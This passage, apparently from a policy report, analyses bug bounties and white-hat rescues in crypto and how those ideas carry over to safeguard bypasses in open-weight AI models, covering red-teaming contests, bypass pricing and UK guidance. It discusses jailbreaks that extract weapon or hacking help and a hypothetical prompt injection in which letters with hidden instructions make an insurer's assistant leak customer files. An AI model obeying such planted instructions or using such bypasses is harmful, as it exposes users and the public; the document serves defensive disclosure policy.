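No one was attacking Primitive Finance, another options platform, when it decided on a rescue in February 2021. The security company Dedaub had found a flaw and confirmed it in a test environment, according to Russo's *Dedaub Claims $250k in Bounty for Primitive Finance Bug*. Immunefi's staff checked the report and worked with another specialist on possible remedies. They concluded that they could protect the money only by using the flaw to take it. Dedaub helped with the operation, which it disclosed when it later audited the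 next version of Primitive (Dedaub, 2021).

They had little choice, because Primitive could neither upgrade nor pause the contract. A pause switch would have given the team more time. On Monday 22 February, Primitive announced that it had rescued 98% of the funds, CryptoPotato (2021) reported. But users who had given the contract permission to take tokens from their wallets still had to revoke it themselves, as Multichain's users did the following year. The counter-exploit had not removed the flaw, so new deposits into those wallets would have been in danger.

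The Nomad bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, lost far more in 2022. Its operator introduced inadequately tested code in June, and attackers began using a flaw in it just over a month later. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, puts the theft at $186 million and the eventual loss to consumers at about $100 million. According to CyberScoop, white hats used the same flaw to save at least $37 million, about a fifth of the total.

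The Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* says other white hats were willing to help but watched for hours as attackers drained the bridge, because they had no legal protection if they joined in. The Security Alliance gives this as its reason for creating its own agreement, so it has reason to stress the legal obstacle. The FTC alleges that Nomad did not react in time because it lacked proper procedures for receiving vulnerability reports and responding to incidents, a problem that a promise not to sue rescuers would not have fixed.

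Repayment was also slow. The FTC's proposed order requires Nomad to give consumers any recovered money it has not already returned. A rescuer can keep funds from a thief and hand them to the project, but users may still have to wait for the project to repay them.

### Agreeing on a rescue in advance

The Security Alliance's Safe Harbor agreement lets a crypto project give people permission to rescue funds before an attack begins. The project publishes a list of the contracts covered, the reward, an emergency contact and an address for returned funds. Anyone who follows the rules when rescuing funds during an attack can rely on the project's promise to pay the reward and not to take legal action.

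A rescuer needs that promise because the rescue involves exploiting the flaw and briefly holding other people's money. The Security Alliance warns that a court could treat these as computer fraud and unauthorised possession. It also explains that permission has to exist beforehand because rescuers may have no time to negotiate terms. They can sometimes see an attacker's transaction a few seconds before it takes effect and may be able to move the money first.

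The rules are meant to make an honest rescue attractive and a fake one pointless:

| Rule | Incentive behind it |
|---|---|
| Act only when an attack has begun or is about to begin | Someone with time to report a flaw should report it, since a rescue risks the money and exposes the method |
| Send the money to the project's named address within 72 hours | A rescuer cannot keep the money while bargaining for a larger reward |
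| Contact the project within six hours of securing the money | Prompt notice makes it harder for a thief to claim good intentions after investigators start looking |
| Whoever began the attack gets no protection or reward | A thief gains nothing by attacking from one account and "rescuing" from another |
| Keep the maximum reward at or below the ordinary bug bounty | A finder earns no more by waiting for an attack than by reporting the flaw |
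| The project cannot change its terms afterwards | Rescuers know what they will receive before they take a legal risk |

The limit on the reward is a recommendation, while the other rules are conditions of the agreement. Suppose a flaw exposes $10 million and the project pays $250,000 for a private report. The Security Alliance suggests paying rescuers 10% of what they recover, up to $1 million. A finder who secretly started an attack and then posed as the rescuer could therefore collect $1 million, four times the payment for a private report. If the maximum were lowered to $250,000, the finder would earn no more this way than by reporting the flaw. Stealing the money could still pay more, so the agreement also depends on rescuers being unwilling to steal.

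ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum accounts, chose that limit. In their proposal, *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, samczsun, dickson and Alexu explain that the limit matches the ENS bug bounty. ENS also requires rescuers to give their legal names and return all the money before it pays them. Lido, a service that holds ether for investors, will not pay somebody under both the agreement and its bug bounty for the same exploit.

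The restriction to active attacks is strict. The Security Alliance tells rescuers that if they have time to read its instructions, they have time to report the flaw, and that an attack a human has time to understand is probably not active. This favours people who run software that watches the blockchain and reacts automatically. Neither Primitive's rescue nor Panoptic's would have met the condition, since no thief had started using either flaw. Both projects authorised the rescues themselves.

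Consent is less certain for users. A project run by its token holders can adopt the agreement by a vote. For users, the Security Alliance tells projects in *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* to add clauses to their websites' terms and conditions. Pettigrove and Bacina explain that users agree to rescues in advance through these clauses. But someone can deposit money through another website, or directly through the contract, without seeing those terms.

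The agreement also does not bind prosecutors. The Security Alliance cautions that rescuers take on many legal risks and may still face criminal charges outside the agreement's scope. A separate defence fund can pay eligible rescuers' legal fees.

### The agreement in use

A year after Safe Harbor launched, projects with $7 billion in combined assets had adopted it. By October 2026, the Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* page listed 33 projects with more than $60 billion. These sums measure how much money the agreement covers and are a poor guide to how much rescuers could save in an attack.

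In November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer's contracts, which tested the agreement in practice. Outside white hats saved about $3.86 million under the agreement, according to Balancer's proposal for distributing the rescued money. One anonymous rescuer saved $2.68 million of that. Three others returned about $49,000 in total and gave up their 10% rewards by not identifying themselves, which suggests that some people will help without payment if they can stay anonymous.

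Working with the security company Certora, Balancer rescued another $4.1 million from pools that attackers had not yet reached. Certora already worked for Balancer, so it earned no Safe Harbor reward. StakeWise, another crypto project, separately recovered about $19.7 million of tokens that it issues. The outsiders therefore saved less than either of these efforts, and less than 4% of what the attackers took. The agreement may still have been worth having, since it cost Balancer nothing until someone returned money, though some of the same people might have acted without it.

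Paying rescuers was less automatic than the Security Alliance's guidance implies. In December 2025, Balancer held a vote on *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko that covered both the rewards and the users' refunds. A governance website lists the proposal as failed but shows no votes against it. Under the proposal, users, who had never asked for a rescue, would have had to release Balancer from liability for the exploit before collecting their share.

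The Security Alliance says that SEAL 911 and other white hats have helped recover more than $150 million from live attacks. But Harrison reports that three of the alliance's projects had raised only $206 towards a $370,000 goal by 23 November 2026, in a funding round connected with The DAO's leftover ether. Publicity then brought the total to about $47,000. The alliance's staff and volunteers had worked on 85 cases in one recent week.

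### Whether a model holds anything to rescue

A counter-exploit works because money in a contract can be in only one place. Once a rescuer has taken it, a thief who uses the flaw finds the contract empty. Flaws in open-weight models rarely have this property:

| | Money in a faulty contract | Operator-facing flaw in a model | Misuse flaw in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the value sits | At a public address | In the operator's files, accounts and services | With people and systems that may have no connection to the model |
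| Whether a rescue ends the danger | Yes, for the money moved | Rarely, because an attacker can copy files that someone else has already copied | No, because every holder can still use the bypass |
| Whether others can see an attack | Usually, and sometimes before it takes effect | The operator may see it in its own records | Not on a private machine |
| Who can consent | The owners, or the project under agreed terms | The operator, though its customers may bear the harm | Nobody can speak for all the potential victims |

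Suppose thieves have started sending letters with hidden instructions to the insurer whose assistant reads its post. A white hat could send a similar letter and get the customers' files first, but the thieves could still get them afterwards, and the customers could then suffer two leaks instead of one. A letter that made the assistant alert the staff would do less harm, but the white hat could telephone the insurer instead. An insurer prepared enough to authorise such letters in advance could also arrange to switch off the assistant.

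The closest match to a crypto rescue would be rescuing money controlled by an AI agent. If a flaw let outsiders make the agent send payments, a white hat could use it to move the balance to an address the owner had named, leaving nothing to steal. The owner could set the terms beforehand. Safe Harbor's rules would suit this case well, whether or not the agent ran on open weights. But few operator-facing flaws are likely to involve value that a rescuer can move so easily.

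Misuse flaws are even less like the crypto cases. Someone who uses a bypass to get instructions for a weapon does not take those instructions away from anyone else. Any number of people can use the same bypass at the same time on their own copies of the model, without leaving a public record. The rule that keeps crypto rescuers honest would be useless here, because nobody could tell when an attack had begun. A rescuer also could not return dangerous knowledge to a recovery address, as one can with crypto funds.

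### Protecting targets before open models catch up

Defenders can still use a model's help before attackers do if it reveals something they can repair. For example, a company can fix the vulnerabilities that a model finds in its software. Amazon's researchers obtained this kind of information when they bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. A finder with a similar bypass for an open-weight model could use it to test widely used software and privately report the vulnerabilities to the software's makers. Old copies of the model would remain just as capable, but they would be less useful against patched software.

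Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies this idea before capable models reach the public. In April 2026, the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. No model can exploit a patched vulnerability, even an open-weight model whose owner has removed all its refusals, so the programme does not depend on knowing which bypass an attacker will use.

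Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, a longer gap than the four months it had found for general ability. Glasswing began in April, so on that estimate, defenders should expect open models to be about as good at hacking by now as Mythos Preview was then.

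This is a rough guide, because Epoch AI's figure describes models in general and any one model may arrive early or late. A developer can also slow the process, as Moonshot did by reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but defenders cannot count on every developer to do so.

For every vulnerability, defenders have to find the flaw, the software maker has to write and test a fix, and users have to install it, all before the gap closes. Suppose the gap is six months and finding the flaw takes two. If the fix takes another three months, users have one month to install it. If the fix takes five, the gap closes before it is ready. Using AI to find flaws faster shortens only the first step, and Lambert's account of security teams struggling to keep up suggests that the later steps already cause delays.

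The choice of participants also affects whose software is protected. A large software company with early access can protect its customers by fixing its own products, while a small company outside the programme has to wait for someone to test its software or report a flaw to it. Letting in more organisations would protect more software, but it would also increase the chance that someone misused the model or leaked the flaws it found. Anthropic withholds details until vendors have patches, which reduces that danger but does not remove it.

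Some targets will never receive a patch. A factory may run machinery whose manufacturer has closed, and an immutable smart contract stays faulty even if someone finds the flaw early. For contracts, defenders can at least use a powerful model to work out which owners to warn and which funds to rescue. Mythos Preview and its successors might therefore make counter-exploits more common in crypto, as more attackers and defenders find flaws in old code. The rescuers would need more staff than the Security Alliance's recent fundraising would pay for.

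The process also starts again with each new closed model, which may find vulnerabilities that the last one missed. Developers keep writing new software too, so a head start in April protects little of the code that companies publish in December unless they also test that code.

### Harms that a head start cannot remove

Preparing targets works best when the target is software. It helps much less against fraud that exploits people's trust, such as the imitation of a familiar voice. Banks can help by adding checks to suspicious payments, but customers will still approve some of those payments. People whose images appear in synthetic sexual abuse material can do even less beforehand.

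Biological harm is the most serious limit on this approach. If a model helped someone make a pathogen more dangerous, defenders could not use the same information to make everyone immune within a few months. A vaccine has to be safe and effective, and governments then have to manufacture and distribute it. Defenders would also need to know which pathogen to prepare for. A detailed list of the most promising pathogens would help an attacker, as a list of vulnerable contracts helps a thief, but potential victims could do far less with it than depositors can with a list of contracts.

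Defenders can prepare in more general ways. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and watch for unusual outbreaks. These measures would help against many pathogens, including natural ones, without anyone publishing or even using a bypass. They reduce the chance or scale of an attack but do not permanently close off a method the way a software patch can.

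Biological defenders may also have less time to prepare than software companies. Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months applies to cybersecurity, not biology, where existing open-weight models nearly matched gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's 2025 tests. Models have changed a great deal since then, but those results give no reason to assume that the gap in biology is as long. Even an equal gap would help biological defenders less, because they need to build laboratories, stockpiles and screening systems, and a finder's warning about one more bypass would not speed up that work much.

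## Whether payment brings flaws to the defenders

Defenders can warn users or rescue their money only after someone tells them about a flaw. Bug bounties are meant to encourage this, but they compete with the finder's other options, such as stealing the money or selling the method.

### When reporting pays more than theft

A finder who is willing to steal can compare the two choices. Reporting earns the bounty, *B*. Theft brings in proceeds worth *V*, which the thief has a chance *q* of keeping, and it carries an expected cost of punishment, *F*. Reporting pays more when:

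*B* > *qV* − *F*

A hypothetical contract holds $20 million and has a flaw that exposes all of it. The project offers the finder 10% of the money at risk, or $2 million. The finder puts the expected cost of punishment at $1 million, perhaps because there is a one-in-ten chance of a prison sentence that they would pay $10 million to avoid.

| Chance of keeping the money | Expected gain from theft, after punishment | Choice that pays more |
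|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | Reporting |
| 10% | $1 million | Reporting |
| 15% | $2 million | Neither |
| 30% | $5 million | Theft |
| 60% | $11 million | Theft |

The choices pay equally when *q* is (*B* + *F*)/*V*, which is 15% here. For a finder who doesn't fear punishment, the figure drops to *B*/*V*, or 10%.

Most finders would probably never steal, so they weigh a bounty against the work of searching, not against what they could steal. Someone with a 1% chance of finding a flaw that earns a $2 million bounty can justify about $20,000 worth of work. A bounty can therefore attract honest finders even when it is too small to persuade a thief to report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

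### Immunefi's 10% rule

Immunefi proposed the 10% figure in 2021. Immunefi's *A DeFi Security Standard* argues that a flaw is worth whatever money it exposes, however little effort it took to find. A thief has to launder the proceeds, may see exchanges freeze them, and risks prison or revenge, whereas a bounty is legal money the finder can spend at once, and it builds a reputation. Immunefi called 10% a starting point and expected to adjust it with experience. It compares the payment to marine salvage, in which someone who saves a ship in danger earns a reward related to its value.

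Few projects can afford a bounty worth a tenth of their users' deposits. Immunefi suggests that projects could pay in their own tokens, build up a fund from fees, or ask users to approve a payment in advance. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, the security researcher samczsun doubts that users would agree. A project has no legal authority to spend deposits, and depositors tend to accept losing 10% only when they are about to lose everything. When deposits grow, a thief can steal more, but the project can't necessarily pay a larger bounty.

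Bounties that grow with deposits can also reward delay. Suppose the $20 million contract is likely to hold $40 million in a year. A finder who waits could earn $4 million instead of $2 million, so waiting pays unless there is at least a 50% chance that somebody else will find the flaw or the project will fix it first.

Immunefi's bounty for flaws in its own contracts limits this problem. It pays 10% of the money at risk when the report arrives, with a $10,000 minimum that Immunefi says is meant to discourage finders from withholding reports. The maximum is $50,000, so waiting doesn't raise the bounty once $500,000 is at risk. But a $50,000 maximum on the hypothetical $20 million contract would cut the bounty to 0.25% of the money at risk, and theft would pay more for anyone with a better than 5.25% chance of keeping the money.

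samczsun would rather spend the money on a new audit every year. A project has to keep a large bounty in reserve for a single serious flaw, while the same sum could pay for several audits, each of which might find any number of flaws. This makes sense for contracts that a project can upgrade. For an immutable contract, an audit after deployment can only lead to a warning or a rescue.

### What crypto projects have paid

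In early February 2022, a thief took about $323 million from Wormhole, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Fortune (2022) reported that Wormhole's developers offered the thief $10 million to explain the attack and return the money. Soon afterwards, Wormhole opened a bounty programme with a top reward of $10 million, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout*.

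On 24 February, a finder known as satya0x reported a different flaw. Wormhole fixed it that day and paid the full $10 million. The contract held $736 million at the time, according to PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted*, so the payment was about 1.4% of that amount.

This case is weak evidence that a bounty worth such a small share of the money at risk can persuade someone to report a flaw instead of stealing. Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* describes a flaw that could have locked up users' money. An attacker might have demanded a ransom or bet on a fall in prices, but could not simply have taken the $736 million.

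A payment by Aurora, another crypto project, is a better test. In 2022, Aurora paid $6 million to a finder called pwning.eth for reporting a flaw that put up to $200 million at risk (Blockworks' *$6M Bounty Paid to White Hat Hacker Likely Averts Sizable DeFi Hack*). The bounty was 3% of that maximum. Unless pwning.eth thought the chance of keeping stolen money was tiny, fear of punishment or honesty must also have influenced the decision to report the flaw.

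The exchange Uniswap later offered more, up to $15.5 million, as McGrath (2024) reported in *Uniswap offers biggest-ever ‘bug bounty,’ promises up to $15.5 million*. These sums are exceptional. By 2024, finders had earned more than $100 million through Immunefi in three years, according to a company announcement that CoinChapter published. Crypto losses in 2023 alone were more than $1.8 billion, according to the same announcement. Bounties for faulty code would not have prevented all of them, because some thieves steal passwords and keys instead.

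Immunefi has since analysed 593 programmes up to February 2026. Of those that had run for at least five years, 93.9% had paid for one or more critical flaws. Bounties do bring in serious reports, but the figure leaves out people who found a flaw and used it, and a project that closed after a theft might not have lasted the five years needed to count.

### Whether the finder will get the money

A finder who reports a flaw may not receive the advertised reward. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes how a project does not want to pay before it has seen the flaw, while a finder does not want to reveal the flaw and then go unpaid. If the finder of the $20 million flaw expects a 70% chance of payment, the $2 million bounty is worth $1.4 million to them. Theft then pays more than reporting if the chance of keeping the money is above 12%, down from 15%.

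Disputes can arise over proof as well as money. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys to bounty programmes. Reviewers closed the reports without paying because they wanted proof that GitGuardian could have obtained only through a real attack.

Immunefi tries to make payment more certain. Projects that want its "standard" badge must sign terms that make the bounty offer a contract and require them to answer reports. Those that scale their top rewards must offer at least 10% of the money at risk (Immunefi). Some programmes, including Immunefi's own, also provide arbitration and use vaults, where a project can set aside money for rewards.

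But Immunefi also recommends advertising "up to" a certain amount, so that a project can pay 1% when a case does not merit 10%. The finder of the $20 million flaw would not know whether to expect $2 million or $200,000. Projects need some discretion because flaws differ, but publishing the criteria would help finders predict the reward.

### Hydra

Breidenbach and colleagues propose a way to make a modest bounty worth more than an attempted theft. In their Hydra system, programmers write several versions of the same contract, called heads, preferably working separately and in different languages. A central contract holds the money and sends each transaction to every head. If the heads all produce the same output, the transaction goes through. If their outputs differ, the central contract cancels the transaction, pays a bounty to whoever exposed the difference, and enters an emergency mode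 that lets the project return the money to its owners.

Someone who finds a flaw in one head can claim a bounty, but to steal, they would have to make every head give the same wrong answer. They could keep the flaw secret while looking for a way to defeat the other heads, but an honest finder might claim the bounty first and leave them with nothing.

Two quantities determine whether waiting is worthwhile. The *exploit gap*, *g*, measures how much more often an input breaks at least one head than breaks the whole system. The other, *a*, is the speed at which all honest finders together discover flaws, divided by the attacker's speed. The attacker is looking for something *g* times rarer, so their chance of finishing first is 1/(*ag* + 1). Even if a successful thief could keep everything, reporting pays more when:

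Bounty > contract balance / (*ag* + 1)

Breidenbach and colleagues estimated *g* from an old NASA experiment with independently written programs. Three versions failed together at least 75 times less often than one version failed, and the average exploit gap was about 4,400. Applied to the hypothetical $20 million contract, these figures give the following minimum bounties:

| Exploit gap | Honest finders together match the attacker's speed | The attacker is ten times faster |
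|---|---|---|
| 75 | $263,000 | $2.35 million |
| 4,400 | $4,500 | $45,400 |

The result depends heavily on the heads failing in different ways. Programmers often make the same mistakes, and if the original specification is wrong, every head may reproduce the error. An attacker who already has a flaw that defeats all the heads has no financial reason to report it unless the bounty exceeds the contract's balance. Users must also accept that the contract may stop, and the emergency mode must work without protection from the heads.

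On a public blockchain, an attacker who has been withholding a flaw can also watch for an honest finder's claim, then pay to have their own processed first. The attacker therefore risks nothing by waiting. Breidenbach and colleagues' solution hides a finder's claim among ordinary payments until it is too late for anyone to get ahead of it. Each claim requires a deposit, so that attackers cannot afford to keep submitting claims just in case. For a $100,000 bounty and a week of competition, the researchers calculate that a deposit of $278 is enough.

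*Enter the Hydra* describes a small Hydra contract deployed on Ethereum with a $3,000 bounty and estimates that the design would work for 76% of the contracts in use. The design is expensive to run because each extra head repeats the work. *SMACS* (2020) reduces that expense by comparing the heads on a separate test network before allowing a transaction.

Hydra cannot help a faulty contract that is already immutable, because the developer has to build in the heads before deployment. It also does not transfer well to language models. Two models can give different answers that are both acceptable, and someone who wants harmful help from an open-weight model can run one head without the others.

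### AI and the cost of searching

AI has made looking for flaws cheap enough that thieves can profit from small smart contracts. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, supported by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, tested AI agents in simulation on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two flaws that a thief could have exploited for a total of $3,694. Searching all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each.

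The search cost an average of $1,738 for each flaw found, against average proceeds of $1,847, leaving a thief a profit of $109. A white hat who earned a 10% bounty would have received about $185 per flaw and lost more than $1,500. Flaws would have to expose an average of $17,380 for a 10% bounty to cover the search cost.

Cheaper searching lowers the amount of money that must be at risk before a search pays for either a white hat or a thief, but the white hat still needs ten times as much at risk as the thief. A minimum bounty of $10,000 would solve this for the finder, but a project with $2,000 in its contract would not offer one. The researchers could not reach an owner for either of the two contracts. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real thief used it to take about $1,000.

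Xiao and colleagues have since estimated that attackers could get 3.4 times as many successful attacks for the same money as six months earlier. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploiting contracts at 37 cents a case, close to the 42.3% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored at $4.45. The models were worse at repairs. Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 22.6% on easy cases and 11.1% on hard ones.

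Projects can gain much more from running these searches than independent white hats can. A project that finds a flaw saves all the exposed money, whereas a white hat earns a tenth of it. If the project searches before deployment, it can still fix the code.

### The cost of checking reports

In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) separate defenders' cost of finding a possible flaw from the costs of checking it, proving that it matters and preparing a fix. They argue that AI moves the bottleneck from finding flaws to these later steps.

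In a hypothetical search, an AI system produces 1,000 possible flaws at $2 each, and a person spends $50 worth of time checking each one. If 5% are genuine, each confirmed flaw costs $1,040. Halving the AI's price would save only $20 per confirmed flaw, but if the genuine share fell to 1% at the original price, the cost would rise to $5,200.

With almost no effort, outsiders can send a company reports that take a long time to check. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. According to Oyama and colleagues, the queue of reports at the bounty platform Bugcrowd grew by 334% in three weeks, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated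 reports.

Other programmes have tightened their terms. GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw in May 2026, and by July it had split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Immunefi limits new finders to one report a day until they earn their first payment. The platform Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Intel stopped paying cash for reports in September 2026, according to Cimpanu (2026, *Intel ends paid bug bounties*).

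Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether such rules help the companies that receive the reports. The rules burden honest finders but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert finders from about 26 to nine. If checking reports costs nothing, the company's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers reach more flaws first. As checking becomes more expensive, the savings from fewer reports grow and eventually outweigh the extra damage. Companies with the most to lose from an attack need a much heavier load of reports before strict rules are worthwhile.

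These results rest on the assumptions that the company keeps its bounty fixed and that the number of reports rises in proportion to finders' effort. Large numbers of careless AI-generated reports could make the second assumption false. Even so, a developer collecting reports of dangerous bypasses has good reason to spend money on reviewers before it excludes new finders.

### The gpt-oss contest

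OpenAI's $500,000 contest, which opened on the day of the gpt-oss release, covered only the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Each team of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry (Turkmenportal), which could describe up to five flaws. Ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each. The judges included people from OpenAI and other laboratories.

The contest's terms favoured openness, requiring entrants to post a write-up on Kaggle, the host website, explaining their strategy and how they found each flaw, and to upload their findings as datasets (*Red‑Teaming Challenge*). By contrast, OpenAI's programme for weapons-related bypasses in its hosted models requires a non-disclosure agreement. The difference is easier to defend because OpenAI had already assumed that attackers would remove gpt-oss's refusals. But according to ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*,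 one finding also held for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. A contest on open weights can therefore publicise weaknesses in hosted models too, so the organiser should check for this before the write-ups appear.

More than 5,900 people took part, in over 600 teams. If every team had been equally likely to win, each team's expected prize would have been about $830 for up to three weeks' work. Publicity was part of the reward. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, promoted its place among the ten winners, and the German research centre MCML announced in *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) that a team led by one of its members had placed in the top 20.

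The contest quickly brought many people to one model and gave them a legal reason to publish what they learned. It came too late to change the copies already released. Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it also asked for "novel" vulnerabilities. This sensibly avoids paying for flaws that are already known, but an operator may be just as interested to learn that a familiar bypass still works.

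### Bounties for bypasses

The biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a rarer find, a universal bypass of safeguards against help with biological weapons. In 2025, each company offered up to $25,000 for one, and OpenAI reserved that sum for the first finder. FAR.AI's lowest estimate of the cost of searching for one in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol was $14,000. Someone who spends that much needs at least a 56% chance of winning a single $25,000 prize to break even on average.

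Ordinary successful attacks are much cheaper. In a contest run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, the top-ranked entrant broke AI agents' safeguards 924 times and won $7,331.59, or about $8 per success. A programme that paid thousands of dollars for every working prompt would soon run out of money, so developers have good reason to reserve large bounties for bypasses that work across many requests.

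Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't pay for reports, but it may attract more of them than this would suggest, because finders can publish their work and get public credit. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,800 months of data from programmes on HackerOne, which found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to higher bounties. However, public credit is of little use to a finder who has a criminal buyer.

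Most of these programmes cover only the organiser's own models. Mozilla's 0DIN accepts reports on any vendor's model, so finders can report a flaw there when the developer offers no bounty. Such a buyer needs a way to recover its costs and must pass the finding to people who can act on it.

### Pricing a flaw that no patch can cancel

A misuse flaw in an open-weight model has no contract balance to set its price. The finder could sell the bypass instead of reporting it, so its value depends on what buyers would pay. They may pay very little for a bypass of a small model, because they can download an altered copy for free or remove the safeguards cheaply. A bypass for a large new model could fetch more, especially if few people can retrain that model.

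Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones, while Google paid about $17 million for all the reports in its bounty programmes in 2025. Crowdfense's customers pay for a reliable attack that nobody else has, because Apple will repair the flaw once it learns of it. A buyer who wants to misuse an open-weight model has less need for exclusive access, since the bypass will keep working on old copies after the developer finds out. The seller may therefore get less from each buyer but can sell to more of them.

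When someone reports a flaw in a smart contract, the project normally repairs or empties the contract, which leaves the finder nothing to steal. But someone who reports a bypass for released weights can collect the bounty and still sell the same method. If the expected income from sales is *S* and the expected loss from punishment is *F*, selling is profitable whenever *S* is greater than *F*, however large the bounty was.

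A payer can change this only by holding money back. Suppose it withholds an amount *H*, which the finder will lose if the payer detects a sale, and the chance of detection is *d*. Selling stops being worthwhile when:

*dH* > *S* − *F*

If three buyers would each pay $40,000 and the expected cost of punishment is $20,000, the finder would gain $100,000 by selling. To deter the sale, the payer has to withhold more than $200,000 if it would detect a sale half the time, or more than $1 million if it would detect only one sale in ten. Detection is likely to be difficult because buyers can use the bypass on private machines. The payer might also blame the finder when somebody else had discovered the same bypass independently, which would make an honest finder less willing to accept a delayed payment.

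The developer's own losses are a poor guide to how much it should pay for a report of a flaw. If a bypass causes an expected $10 million of harm to the public but costs the developer only $200,000 in lost business, a self-interested developer will pay no more than $200,000. Paying the full $10 million might not be sensible either, because the public would still be exposed to anyone else who knows or discovers the method.

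It would be better to base the price on what defenders can do with the report. They can block the bypass on hosted services, train the next model to resist it, and check whether other models share the weakness. If the bypass also works on a hosted model, fixing it there makes it less valuable to buyers, and a bounty can compete with the illegal market much as it does in crypto. If it works only on old private copies, the report may be worth at most a small payment and public credit.

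### Who should pay

The developer is the obvious payer while it exists and still offers the model. But it may have closed or withdrawn the model, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, or it may exclude the flaw from its programme. The people who publish altered versions are often hobbyists with no money for bounties. Other possible payers gain different things from a report:

| Payer | Reason to pay | Likely difficulty |
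|---|---|---|
| Developers jointly | One report may help protect several companies' models | Developers that stay out of the fund may benefit without contributing |
| Hosting firms | They can filter bypasses and protect their customers | They have little interest in models they no longer offer |
| Governments | The public bears much of the harm | Intelligence agencies may want to keep a flaw for their own use |

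A joint fund, like the one in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse proposal, suits bypasses that work on several companies' models. Companies whose models are more widely used could contribute more, so a small developer would pay less than OpenAI. A developer that refused to join would still benefit from better shared defences, but the fund could give members earlier access to the details of each bypass.

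Hosting firms have a stronger reason to pay for flaws that affect operators, because their customers would suffer the damage and might leave. A company that runs its own copy of a model has a similar reason to pay, though it may hope someone else pays first. An industry fund for the most popular open-weight models could spread the cost among these businesses.

Governments are best placed to pay for reports of serious misuse flaws in models that nobody maintains, because they do not need to make a profit and already pay for protection against biological and cyber attacks. They should pay through an independent body that tells the other affected parties about each report, so that an agency cannot buy a flaw and keep it secret. Even then, the money would buy only warnings and better defences elsewhere.

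A bounty is worth more to whoever pays it while a model is only hosted, because a fix then reaches every user. To discourage finders from waiting until the weights are public, the payer could lower the bounty on the day they are released. If the bounty were $100,000 before that day and $10,000 afterwards, a finder who waited would give up $90,000 and risk someone else reporting the bypass first.

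## What law and official guidance require when no fix is possible

Most laws and official guidance assume that a company that receives a report of a flaw will prepare a fix. Britain has the clearest instructions for companies that cannot fix a flaw, but they are voluntary. The European Union has binding rules, but they do not fit released weights well. China, where developers make the strongest open-weight models, restricts what people who find flaws may publish. The United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements and on lawsuits after someone has been harmed.

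### Britain's voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code. Several of them concern flaws without a fix:

- Developers must tell system operators, the organisations that run a model, about security threats that the developers cannot resolve. Operators must then tell the people who use the system.
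- Developers and operators must each publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy.
- Developers must supply security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they cannot.

Under the first requirement, the insurer whose assistant reads letters would learn of the hidden-instruction flaw and could restrict the assistant's access to files. The code recommends that the warning describe the risk in detail and suggest how to respond. It sets no deadline and does not call for publishing a working attack. A developer that follows the code can keep the attack method private, but it must warn operators about a flaw that affects them even if no patch exists.

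The code does not require anyone to warn people outside the system, such as a customer whose file the assistant might leak. It calls these people "affected entities" and recommends only that developers and operators support them during and after an incident.

The code says some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models, and refers developers to *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned from the security architect Sotiropoulos. The guide applies each provision to several imaginary organisations, including a small one that releases a language model openly. That organisation does not have to limit how often people can query the model, but the requirements on unfixable flaws still apply. It should tell users about the remaining risks and recommend safeguards such as content moderation. It should also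 publish an email address for vulnerability reports and promise to respond within 48 hours. If some customers cannot update an old version because it depends on outdated software, the organisation should advise them to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an attack can do.

The customers in the last example would install the update if they could. The guide includes no plan for a holder who refuses an update. It also excludes misuse from its scope, although it lists some controls that may help against misuse.

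Sotiropoulos also suggests automatic updates for weights, in which an operator's software would fetch, test and install each new release. This could greatly increase the share of willing operators who receive a correction, though a company that has retrained the model on its own data would still have to repeat the retraining. The code requires developers to publish hashes of their models' components so that recipients can check that the files are authentic. An operator could use the same hashes to check whether a warning applies to its copy.

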